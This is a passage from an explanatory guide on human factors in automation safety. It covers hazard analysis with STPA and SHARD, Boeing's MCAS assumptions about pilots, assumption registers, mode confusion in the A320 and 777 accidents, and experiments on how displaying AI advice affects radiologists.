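The wrong classifications occurred in step 1 (raw output), and the discarded positions and wrong predictions occurred in step 2 (processing). For most of the approach, the system therefore had no correct prediction to pass on, so no display could have shown one. By 1.2 seconds before impact, however, the system had identified an imminent collision, but it did not alert the operator for another second. This delay was a failure of both processing and presentation (steps 2 and 3).

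An earlier point in the sequence is a less clear case. For more than four seconds, the system had registered something in the road ahead and kept changing its classification, while the operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. A display could have shown the operator that uncertainty. But the NTSB report does not establish how often classifications changed on uneventful trips, and if they changed often, operators would have learned to ignore the display. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident ended exaggerate what those involved could have foreseen.

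The one-second delay probably mattered less than it first appears. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had braked immediately within the software's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left the operator little time to react. Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking might have done much more, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three.

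The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. Such an operator would probably have prevented the crash without any change to the interface.

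Her inattention was also foreseeable. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet its supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An STPA of the car would have included the entry "operator does not brake when a person is in the car's way", and "operator is looking at a phone" is an obvious scenario for it. Considering that scenario together with the suppression reveals the conflict, since the software was holding back so that the operator could act, but nothing told the operator to act. Applying the guide word "late" to the alert would have revealed the same weakness.

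After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, let the car brake to soften an impact, and left Volvo's systems on. It also put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this does not show that the suppression was unnecessary at the speeds it was introduced for.

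### A robot in the mammography room

The Tempe analysis followed a death, but Stefanakos and colleagues analysed a system that is still a research prototype. The system, MammoBot, has two robotic arms that support patients with reduced upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold the patient themselves because of the radiation.

The team worked with radiographers, roboticists, lawyers and patient representatives. They drew the procedure as eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and applied the five SHARD words to each action and decision. They then used STPA only for what the radiographer and patient might do. Radiographers might approve a posture before the patient is still, or trigger the X-ray without checking stability. Patients might move too soon or fail to mention discomfort. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any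 stage:

- missing a step
- getting unclear feedback
- misreading the system's status
- acting too early or too late
- trusting the automation too much
- being physically or mentally unable to respond
- misunderstanding an instruction

Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system state rather than broken components. Human errors were most common when the system determines the patient's posture and moves the arms, and were rare at start-up. The finding fits Tempe, but it partly reflects the method. Two of the five SHARD guide words concern timing, as do two of STPA's four kinds of unsafe action, so an analysis built on them will identify many timing hazards. The study also has no record of clinical use to check the list against.

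The design changes are more persuasive than the tally because each removes a specific opportunity for error. Originally, the robot had to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. After the analysis, it may carry out a command only once start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit starts then. The team made this change after asking what would happen if a command came too early; until then, a fast response had looked like a safety feature. New requirements also add a pause for the patient to settle after each change of posture, and a fresh check after any interruption. With these changes, the patient's safety no longer depends on the radiographer judging the timing perfectly.

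### A hazard table for an imaging tool

The table applies both methods to the invented X-ray tool. H1 is an all-clear report for a patient with signs of serious disease, and H2 is a patient without disease who is waiting for a biopsy.

| Found by | What goes wrong | Hazard | Constraint on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The tool fails to analyse an X-ray, and the viewer shows no boxes, just as it does for a normal result | H1 | Show "not analysed" and "nothing found" differently |
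| Late | A flag arrives after the radiologist has signed | H1 | Send late flags to a named person and reopen the report |
| Early | Boxes appear before the radiologist has searched the image, and the search stops at the boxes | H1 | Hold back the boxes until the radiologist records a first reading |
| Wrong | The viewer rotates the image but not the box, which now marks healthy tissue | H1, H2 | Move boxes and image together, and test every viewing mode |
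| Outdated | Boxes from a first X-ray stay on screen after a repeat | H1, H2 | Clear all results when a new image loads |
| Wrong patient | The software files a result under another patient's record | H1, H2 | Match patient and image identifiers before display |
| Misread | The radiologist takes amber for a warning about image quality | H1 | State the meaning in words beside the colour |
| STPA, belief about the tool | The radiologist believes the tool checks for every disease, but it checks only for nodules | H1 | Name the condition checked beside every result |
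| STPA, missing feedback | The department raises a threshold, and radiologists still read "no box" as they did before | H1 | Tell radiologists before a threshold changes, and track missed nodules |

A real table would also record causes, existing protection, severity and the person responsible for each change. Every constraint needs its own analysis too. For example, holding back the boxes protects the radiologist's search but creates a new way for a flag to arrive late.

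No one can show that such a table is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", but that claim doesn't cover the contexts and beliefs that could lead to those actions, which have no fixed number. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that SHARD depends on the analysts' creativity, and that its results lose value if the finished product differs from the design they analysed.

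To write the amber row, someone on the team has to know what amber meant in the radiologist's previous product, and neither method supplies that knowledge. A team made up only of the tool's developers would probably leave the row out, and the finished table would not show that it was missing.

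## Checking what the safety assessment assumes about the operator

Every hazard in such a table needs a severity rating, and the rating often depends on whether someone is expected to step in. An aircraft that starts to pitch down by itself causes extra work if the pilots correct it at once, and may crash if they don't. The more the safety team expects of the pilots, the milder the rating and the less the team has to prove about the equipment. If pilots don't respond as the team assumed, equipment that meets all its requirements may be far less reliable than it needs to be.

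### How an assumed response relaxes the requirements

Aircraft certification sorts failures into classes by their effect and limits how often each class may occur. Above the mildest class, "minor", the usual limits are:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
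| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A single fault must also never be enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

Suppose an unwanted nose-down movement would destroy the aircraft if nobody corrected it. The movement is catastrophic if the safety team rates it on that outcome. If the team assumes that the pilots will correct it, the only remaining effect is extra work for them, and the rating drops to major. The permitted failure rate then rises 10,000-fold, and a design that depends on one sensor becomes acceptable.

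That step relies on an assumption about the crew, which the method does not require anyone to write down. If the fault occurs as often as "major" allows, and crashes must stay below one per billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 may fail to correct it. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulator trials with no failures.

Carmakers give drivers similar credit under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It combines the severity of the possible injury, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and controllability, meaning how likely the driver and others are to avoid the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. For potentially fatal injuries in an everyday situation, controllability alone decides the level:

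| Controllability class | Drivers who would avoid harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |
| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C0 | Practically all | None, only ordinary quality management |

Moving from C3 to C2 relaxes the target for random hardware failures from one failure in 100 million hours to one in 10 million. The tenfold difference makes sense if nine drivers in ten actually avoid the harm. If only half do, the electronics can pass every test at ASIL C and still not be reliable enough.

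Medical teams can give the operator the same credit less formally. Jia and colleagues, for example, rated a misplaced spot on a biopsy slide as negligible on the assumption that pathologists would keep searching the rest of the slide.

### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of such credit being misplaced. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The automation did not use machine learning, but the mistake was in the assumptions about pilots and could just as easily occur with a learned component. This account follows the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on the preliminary accident reports and examined how Boeing had assessed the design.

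The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), to counter this. If a sensor reported too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reported angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

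Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, up to the limit of its authority, and rated this hazard "major". In March 2016 it decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating. It told the NTSB that the assessment rested on assumptions that included these four:

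- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew follows the procedures it has memorised in training to eliminate or reduce the problem.

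Boeing used these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, for flight controls on all its models. The FAA's flight test guide states, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". The weakness was therefore in the accepted method as well as in Boeing's use of it.

Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for that, which includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. On the accident flights, however, MCAS ran for nine or ten seconds, stopped, and began again after the pilots had re-trimmed, which probably made it harder to recognise as a runaway.

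### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing made the simulator move the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. It wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, a faulty sensor caused the movement and affected much more than the trim.

| What the pilots experienced | Simulator tests | Real flights |
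|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier control column, nose moving down | Yes | All three |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | All three |
| Alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree | No | All three |
| Master Caution alert | No | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |

Besides distracting the pilots, the additional indications called for different actions. A stick shaker means that the nose may be too high, and pilots usually respond by lowering it, but these pilots needed to stop the nose from going down. The airspeed alert has its own checklist. The crews in the air had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, whereas a pilot in the simulator had only one problem, with an obvious remedy.

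### How three crews responded

The fault first appeared the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew was flying the same aircraft. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight. After the crew had countered several nose-down movements, the captain noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the trim out again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed.

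On 29 October 2018 the next crew, on Lion Air 610, asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed. They countered the first nose-down movements and extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew re-trimmed each time but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

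Nine days later the FAA ordered an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure. It described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain first used the electric trim about 12 seconds after the first nose-down movement began, and reversed only part of that movement. After a second movement the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was working again, which suggests someone had switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

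Crews on all three flights re-trimmed, as the third assumption predicted, but MCAS reversed the correction. None went straight to the runaway procedure after the first movement. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 10,000, which the "major" rating could imply. If crews failed independently at that rate, the chance of two failures in three encounters would be about 3 in 100 million.

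### An alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to have an alert for this fault, a message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing disclosed in May 2019 that the delivered display software had linked the alert to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it did not work on aircraft without the gauge. Boeing's engineers had discovered this in 2017, a few months after deliveries began. The company judged that it did not affect safety and left the correction for a later software update. The alert was not working on the Lion Air aircraft.

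Endsley (2019) explains in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her testimony to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, that Boeing had classed both the gauge and the alert as supplemental information. That judgement might have been reasonable before MCAS existed, but she argues that Boeing should have reconsidered it once MCAS depended on the sensors.

The alert may not have saved either flight. It would have pointed to the shared cause of the other alerts, but before the first crash pilots had never heard of MCAS and had no reason to connect a sensor message with the trim. The alert would also have added another message when the crews already had too many.

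### How much training and maintenance contributed

Other failures contributed too. Endsley cites a simple maintenance error in the Lion Air accident, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training. On the Ethiopian flight, engine power stayed high and the speed rose to about 340 knots, which made the plane much harder to trim by hand. Endsley thinks the crew probably lost track of their speed while the captain struggled with the controls, helped only by a very inexperienced first officer.

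Experts also disagreed about how much to blame certification. Claims Journal (2020) reported that a panel appointed by the US Transportation Department blamed the problems with the 737 MAX's certification on decades-old assumptions about pilots. But the same panel considered the process effective overall, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

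These points weaken the idea that better alerts alone would have prevented both crashes, but they don't justify the four assumptions. Airlines differ in training, experience and maintenance, so an assumption about pilots has to hold for the crews who will fly the aircraft. Training also has limits. Endsley cites a study of another automation-related accident in which 10 of 12 pilots put in the same situation made the same error as the original crew.

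### Building an assumption register

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by human-factors specialists from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, found no existing guidance on how to validate what safety assessments assume about crews. Its first recommendation is that industry create a method to document, trace and validate these assumptions.

An assumption register is a simple way to start, and it works for drivers and radiologists as well as pilots. A team can build one in five steps:

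1. **Find the assumptions.** For each hazard, ask what rating it would get if the operator did nothing. If that rating is worse, the team has assumed a response. Record what the operator must detect, how they must diagnose it, what they must do, and how much time they have.
2. **Trace each one to its source.** The source may be a measurement, a rule, experience with an earlier product, or somebody's judgement. The FAA's guide allowed Boeing to assume immediate action, but that permission is no evidence that pilots act immediately.
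3. **Reproduce every indication.** Start from the fault and follow the bad signal into every system that uses it, noting each light, sound, message and movement that results. Use the production software in the configurations customers buy. Otherwise the test may include an alert that many of them will never get.
4. **Test with representative operators.** Don't tell them what is about to fail, and measure time from the start of the fault. GAMA wants tests of each function both alone and together with other systems, including systems the new design leaves unchanged.
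5. **Act on the result.** If operators fall short, raise the severity rating or change the design. Reopen the entry whenever something it depends on changes, as Boeing should have done when MCAS began to use the sensors.

GAMA proposes matching the effort of checking an assumption to how critical the operator's task is, how novel and complex the design is, and how confident the team is in the assumption. Someone independent should also run the most important tests. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's own simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the MAX's recertification.

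As an invented example, take a car with partial driving automation whose camera connector fails in a motorway bend. The steering assistance stops, and the car runs straight on. At 100 km/h, in a bend with a radius of 800 metres, a car that starts with 0.9 metres to spare on each side crosses the lane marking after about 1.4 seconds. The carmaker has claimed class C2, so at least 90% of drivers must avoid harm. The team decides to require that they keep the car in its lane, and its register entry might look like this:

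| Part | Assumption | Source | Check still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The driver notices the chime | Test of the chime alone in a quiet car | Repeat with music and every other message the fault triggers |
| Diagnosis | The driver understands that the car has stopped steering | Designer's judgement | Watch what drivers look at and do first |
| Action | The driver turns the wheel far enough to stay in the lane | Tests of an older model with lighter steering | Repeat with the new steering |
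| Time | All of this takes less than 1.4 seconds | Calculation from speed, bend and lane width | Measure from the moment the steering stops |

The same connector may also supply the automatic braking and the speed-limit display, so the driver could get three messages at once. Testing only the steering chime would repeat Boeing's mistake. A driver who took two seconds to respond would already be a metre over the line, so the team might do better to keep the steering working for a few seconds on a backup sensor.

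The register's questions also apply to a recent FAA decision. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) describes a fault that can make an automated navigation function unavailable after a missed approach, when pilots are already busy. The FAA decided in October 2026 that this was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the indications are "clear and unambiguous". That may well be right, since losing a function is usually easier to handle than fighting an unwanted movement. But the decision still relies on the pilots' response, and the FAA's quoted statement gives no source for that assumption. An assessor would want to know who tested the indications and what else was happening in the cockpit at the time.

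### What has changed in US certification

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of all other large US-certified airplanes, to revisit every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that could accompany the fault and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show crews which failure to deal with first, and then to require such systems.

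Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* attributes the reforms to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which led to the aircraft being grounded worldwide for 20 months. The Act added a rule, now in the US Code's *Pilot training requirements*, for new or amended designs of airliners with 30 or more seats. Before the FAA certifies such a design, the manufacturer must show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect the scientific consensus among human-factors experts.

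However, this duty begins only the day after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the Act. That section also requires an expert review of such assumptions. Anyone who cites the duty in a safety argument should first check that those regulations are in force. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) calls that aircraft the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements, but this does not show whether the response-time rule applied to it.

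The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the general rules for safety assessments, mainly to control hidden failures. The accompanying guidance covers how applicants should identify and justify their assumptions. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations it addresses, none of them among the seven from 2019.

Congress also changed the US Code to bar the FAA from certifying a large airplane unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications from before 27 December 2020 are exempt. For the MAX family, Congress instead required two changes or their equivalents, which the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes. One is a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system, in which software estimates the angle from other flight data to check the physical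 sensors. The other is a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

The deadlines for both changes depended on when the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, which it did on 20 October 2026. It had already certified the smallest, the 737-7, in August (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026), so all four models are now certified. From 20 October 2027, a newly built MAX must have both changes to receive its airworthiness certificate. From 20 October 2029, nobody may operate any MAX without them. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* adds that Boeing must pay for the changes and that airlines should assess how the changes affect their procedures.

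Until then, MAX aircraft already in service may fly without the changes. However, Boeing revised MCAS before the MAX returned to service, and it now compares both sensors. The shut-off would have helped the first Lion Air crew, whose stick shaker ran for the whole flight. But it also relies on pilots to silence only false warnings, even when they are overloaded and their instruments disagree, and that assumption needs its own entry in the register.

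## Choosing what the display shows

Whether pilots can tell a false stall warning from a real one depends largely on what else the display shows them for comparison. For any output, designers must decide which information to show, in what units, where and when, and what the operator sees when there is nothing to report. Some of the best evidence on these choices comes from two accidents with conventional automation, and from experiments in which researchers kept the AI's answers the same and changed only how they were presented.

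### An answer, or the material for one

A display can give the operator an answer to accept or reject, or information to reason with. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of AI information with 25 physicians, who thought aloud as they worked through complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The eight included a recommended plan, a note of what was unusual about the patient, and what other physicians had done. Some information helped the physicians resolve contradictory signs, and some made them consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Thinking aloud reveals what physicians consider but not whether their decisions improve, so the study is more useful for choosing which designs to test than for deciding which is best.

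A display that shows only the model's answer is quick to read and easy to score in a test. It suits a collision warning, which leaves no time for reasoning. It is weakest in difficult cases, where the model is less reliable and the operator has nothing to check the answer against. If experts complain that the tool shows them only what they already know, this display may be the wrong choice. Sivaraman and colleagues describe this as a frequent complaint about tools that flag high-risk patients.

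A car with partial driving automation can display the vehicles, lanes and pedestrians it has detected. A driver who sees a stopped lorry on the road but not on the display has a reason to brake without waiting for the car to. But checking the display means looking away from the road, and at 100 km/h a car travels about 42 metres in a glance of one and a half seconds. The display also has to be steady enough that drivers do not learn to ignore it. A carmaker can test whether the display helps by giving two groups of drivers in a simulator the same undetected lorry, one group with the display and one without, and comparing when they brake, since asking drivers whether they liked the display would not show whether it helped.

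### Similar digits for an angle and a speed

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed meant losing about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

A320 pilots set the descent with one knob and read the setting in one small window. A push-button switched both between flight path angle mode and vertical speed mode. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, "-3.3" in the window meant 3.3 degrees down, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. A label near the digits gave the active mode, but a pilot in the wrong mode would have seen almost the number he expected. Acting as though a machine is in one mode when it is in another is called mode confusion.

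Mode confusion probably caused the crash, but the Commission of Investigation could not establish the reason for the steep descent with any certainty. Its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes it as "quite probable" that the crew misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit malfunctioned. The aircraft was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but no recorder stored what the window showed. The FAA account calls the mix-up "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

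The crew could also have noticed the error from their instruments, which showed a descent rate four times too high, a nose-down attitude and rising speed. But the pilots had changed their plan late, were still turning to line up with the runway, and left out most of the required cross-checks. Neither had much experience on the A320 (162 and 61 hours). The Commission of Investigation blamed these lapses as well as the display, which it considered adequate for normal flight but unlikely to alert a crew that had made an error.

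European authorities had required the A320 to show the crew which mode was active, and it did so with a small text label, which works only if the pilot looks straight at it and decodes it. The Commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* criticized all new aircraft of the time for this. It also noted that the navigation screen showed a detailed map but no vertical profile, which may have encouraged the crew to concentrate on lining up.

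After the accident, the window showed vertical speed in full, as "-3300", which a pilot can distinguish from "-3.3" at a glance. The Commission of Investigation also wanted the target value repeated on the main flight display, because pilots were taught to enter a command on the control panel and then check it on that display.

The Commission of Investigation found that other crews had already made the same kind of mistake in at least two very similar incidents, in different countries. Neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities had known about them. In both, a ground proximity warning alerted the crew, but Air Inter's A320s did not have that system. At least one airline had banned the angle mode to avoid paying for the extra training it thought pilots needed. Someone needs to collect reports of errors that operators catch in time, because these are often the first sign of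 a bad choice of units.

An imaging tool can easily contain the same trap. Suppose one field shows either a nodule's diameter in millimetres or its growth since the last scan in per cent, depending on a menu setting. A radiologist who reads "12" may mistake a small change for a large nodule. Designers can avoid this by giving each quantity its own place on the screen and printing the unit beside every number. A team can check the result by showing radiologists the screen for one second and asking them to say aloud what they saw, including the unit.

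### Automatic speed control at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The crew did not realise that the autothrottle had stopped adjusting engine power to hold the chosen airspeed.

The aircraft had been too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set, which was 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, this sequence put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the crew tried to climb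 away too late.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late attempt to climb away. It found that the complexity of the automation, and shortcomings in how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it, also contributed.

Clearer digits would not have helped this crew, because the word HOLD appeared on the pilots' main displays and did not resemble the name of another mode. But HOLD describes what the autothrottle does with the levers, so a pilot has to remember what that means for the speed. A label such as "SPEED NOT CONTROLLED" would state the consequence directly, though a pilot who never looks at the label would still miss it. Drivers have a similar problem when a car changes how much they have to do, as with Ford's hands-free and hands-required indicators.

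A team can look for this kind of confusion by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what the machine will do next. Asking only for the name of the mode is a weaker test, because a pilot could correctly answer "HOLD" and still expect the autothrottle to protect the speed.

### Marking the image and keeping the record

In medical imaging, researchers can isolate the effect of the display by inventing the AI's answers. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image and believed it came from a real program. The answers were the same in all three sessions, and 12 were deliberately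 wrong.

The experimenter told the radiologists either that the AI result would stay on file or that it would be deleted. In one session, a box marked the suspicious region on every image labelled "Abnormal". The table covers only the 12 cases with wrong answers.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" (4 cases) | Healthy patients sent for a scan when the AI said "Abnormal" (8 cases) |
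|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The harm from wrong answers is clear, but the evidence on how to display answers is much weaker. The box significantly reduced missed cancers but not unnecessary scans, and deleting the result significantly reduced unnecessary scans but not missed cancers. The analysis covers only five radiologists because a sixth realized the cover story was false. Each percentage for missed cancers is therefore based on 20 decisions, and the apparent benefit of the box is a difference of two or three decisions. The session with the box also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

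It is also odd that a box would help with these cancers, since images labelled "Normal" had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. This is plausible, but practice could have the same effect.

Record-keeping may have this effect because a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI has a harder time defending the decision if the AI's answer is on file. But a hospital that deletes the answers can no longer count how often its radiologists dismiss correct flags, which it needs to calculate the joint error rate. Keeping the answers and recording a short reason for each disagreement might be a better compromise, but the hospital would need to check that the extra typing did not itself push radiologists towards agreeing with the AI.

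### Why a persuasive marking works for wrong answers too

Drawing a box around a suspected finding on an image can make the model's answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right. The software draws the same box around a tumour as around a harmless crossing of ribs. In both cases, the box gives the reader a specific place to look, a finding to agree with, and less reason to search the rest of the image.

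A larger online experiment in 2022 tested this with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a fictitious AI tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical image of the suggested disease, with a note that the tool had found it similar to the patient's X-ray.

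| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the effect.

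Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. By these figures, showing boxes instead of similar cases would add roughly 67 correct diagnoses when the tool is right and lose two or three when it is wrong. The loss is uncertain because each physician saw only two wrong answers. It could be as high as 11 diagnoses, according to a simple calculation that treats every answer as independent. Even then, boxes would still be better unless each added error did at least six times as much harm as each error avoided. That could happen if the added errors were missed cancers and the avoided ones were unnecessary scans, so a team should count these two kinds of error separately.

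The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* makes that comparison for radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for diseased and healthy patients) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain presumably came from fewer false alarms. Designers want this pattern because it suggests that the explanations helped radiologists reject some wrong answers.

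Explanations also differ in which errors they expose. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied tools that judge how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but did not help them check the reasoning behind the overall stage. The radiologists most trusted the type that matched their own clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort.

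Measuring users' trust is a poor substitute for measuring these effects. Of seven imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, but higher trust is an improvement only if the answers are reliable enough to justify it. Familiar reasoning may also raise trust slightly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it more when its stated reasons overlapped with their own, though the correlation was only 0.087. A team that wants to know whether a marking is safe should plot how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If both rates rise together, the marking is making users accept more answers without helping them tell right ones from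 wrong ones.

### Before, alongside or after the first reading

Showing the AI's output before or alongside the clinician's own reading saves time and directs the clinician's attention to what they might overlook. It also gives them an answer before they have formed their own. Bach and colleagues list such order effects among the ways people come to rely on AI too much. If a clinician is relying on the tool too much, their misses will cluster in parts of the image that the tool left unmarked.

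Showing the output only after the reader has searched the case keeps it from influencing that first search, which is one argument for approving a tool only as a second read, as the FDA did with Paige Prostate. But the reading takes longer, and Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a second opinion may not influence experts who have already made up their minds. If it doesn't, the records will contain almost no changed readings, even on cases where the tool was right.

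Looking at the X-ray first is also weaker protection than it seems. In the 2022 experiment, physicians had to open the X-ray before they saw the advice, but they did not have to write down a diagnosis first. When the advice was wrong, they got only about a quarter of the cases right. Even a clinician who has reached the right answer can drop it. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, which compared physicians' readings before and after they saw a commercial tool's output, describes a physician who correctly found a cancer but withdrew the finding because the tool had missed it. Other physicians used the tool to correct their own misses.

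Before-and-after studies of this kind cannot show which order is best, because the physician always gets a second look at the image, which might help even without AI. A fair comparison would randomly assign physicians to see the output before, while or after they read the image, and give all three groups the same total reading time.

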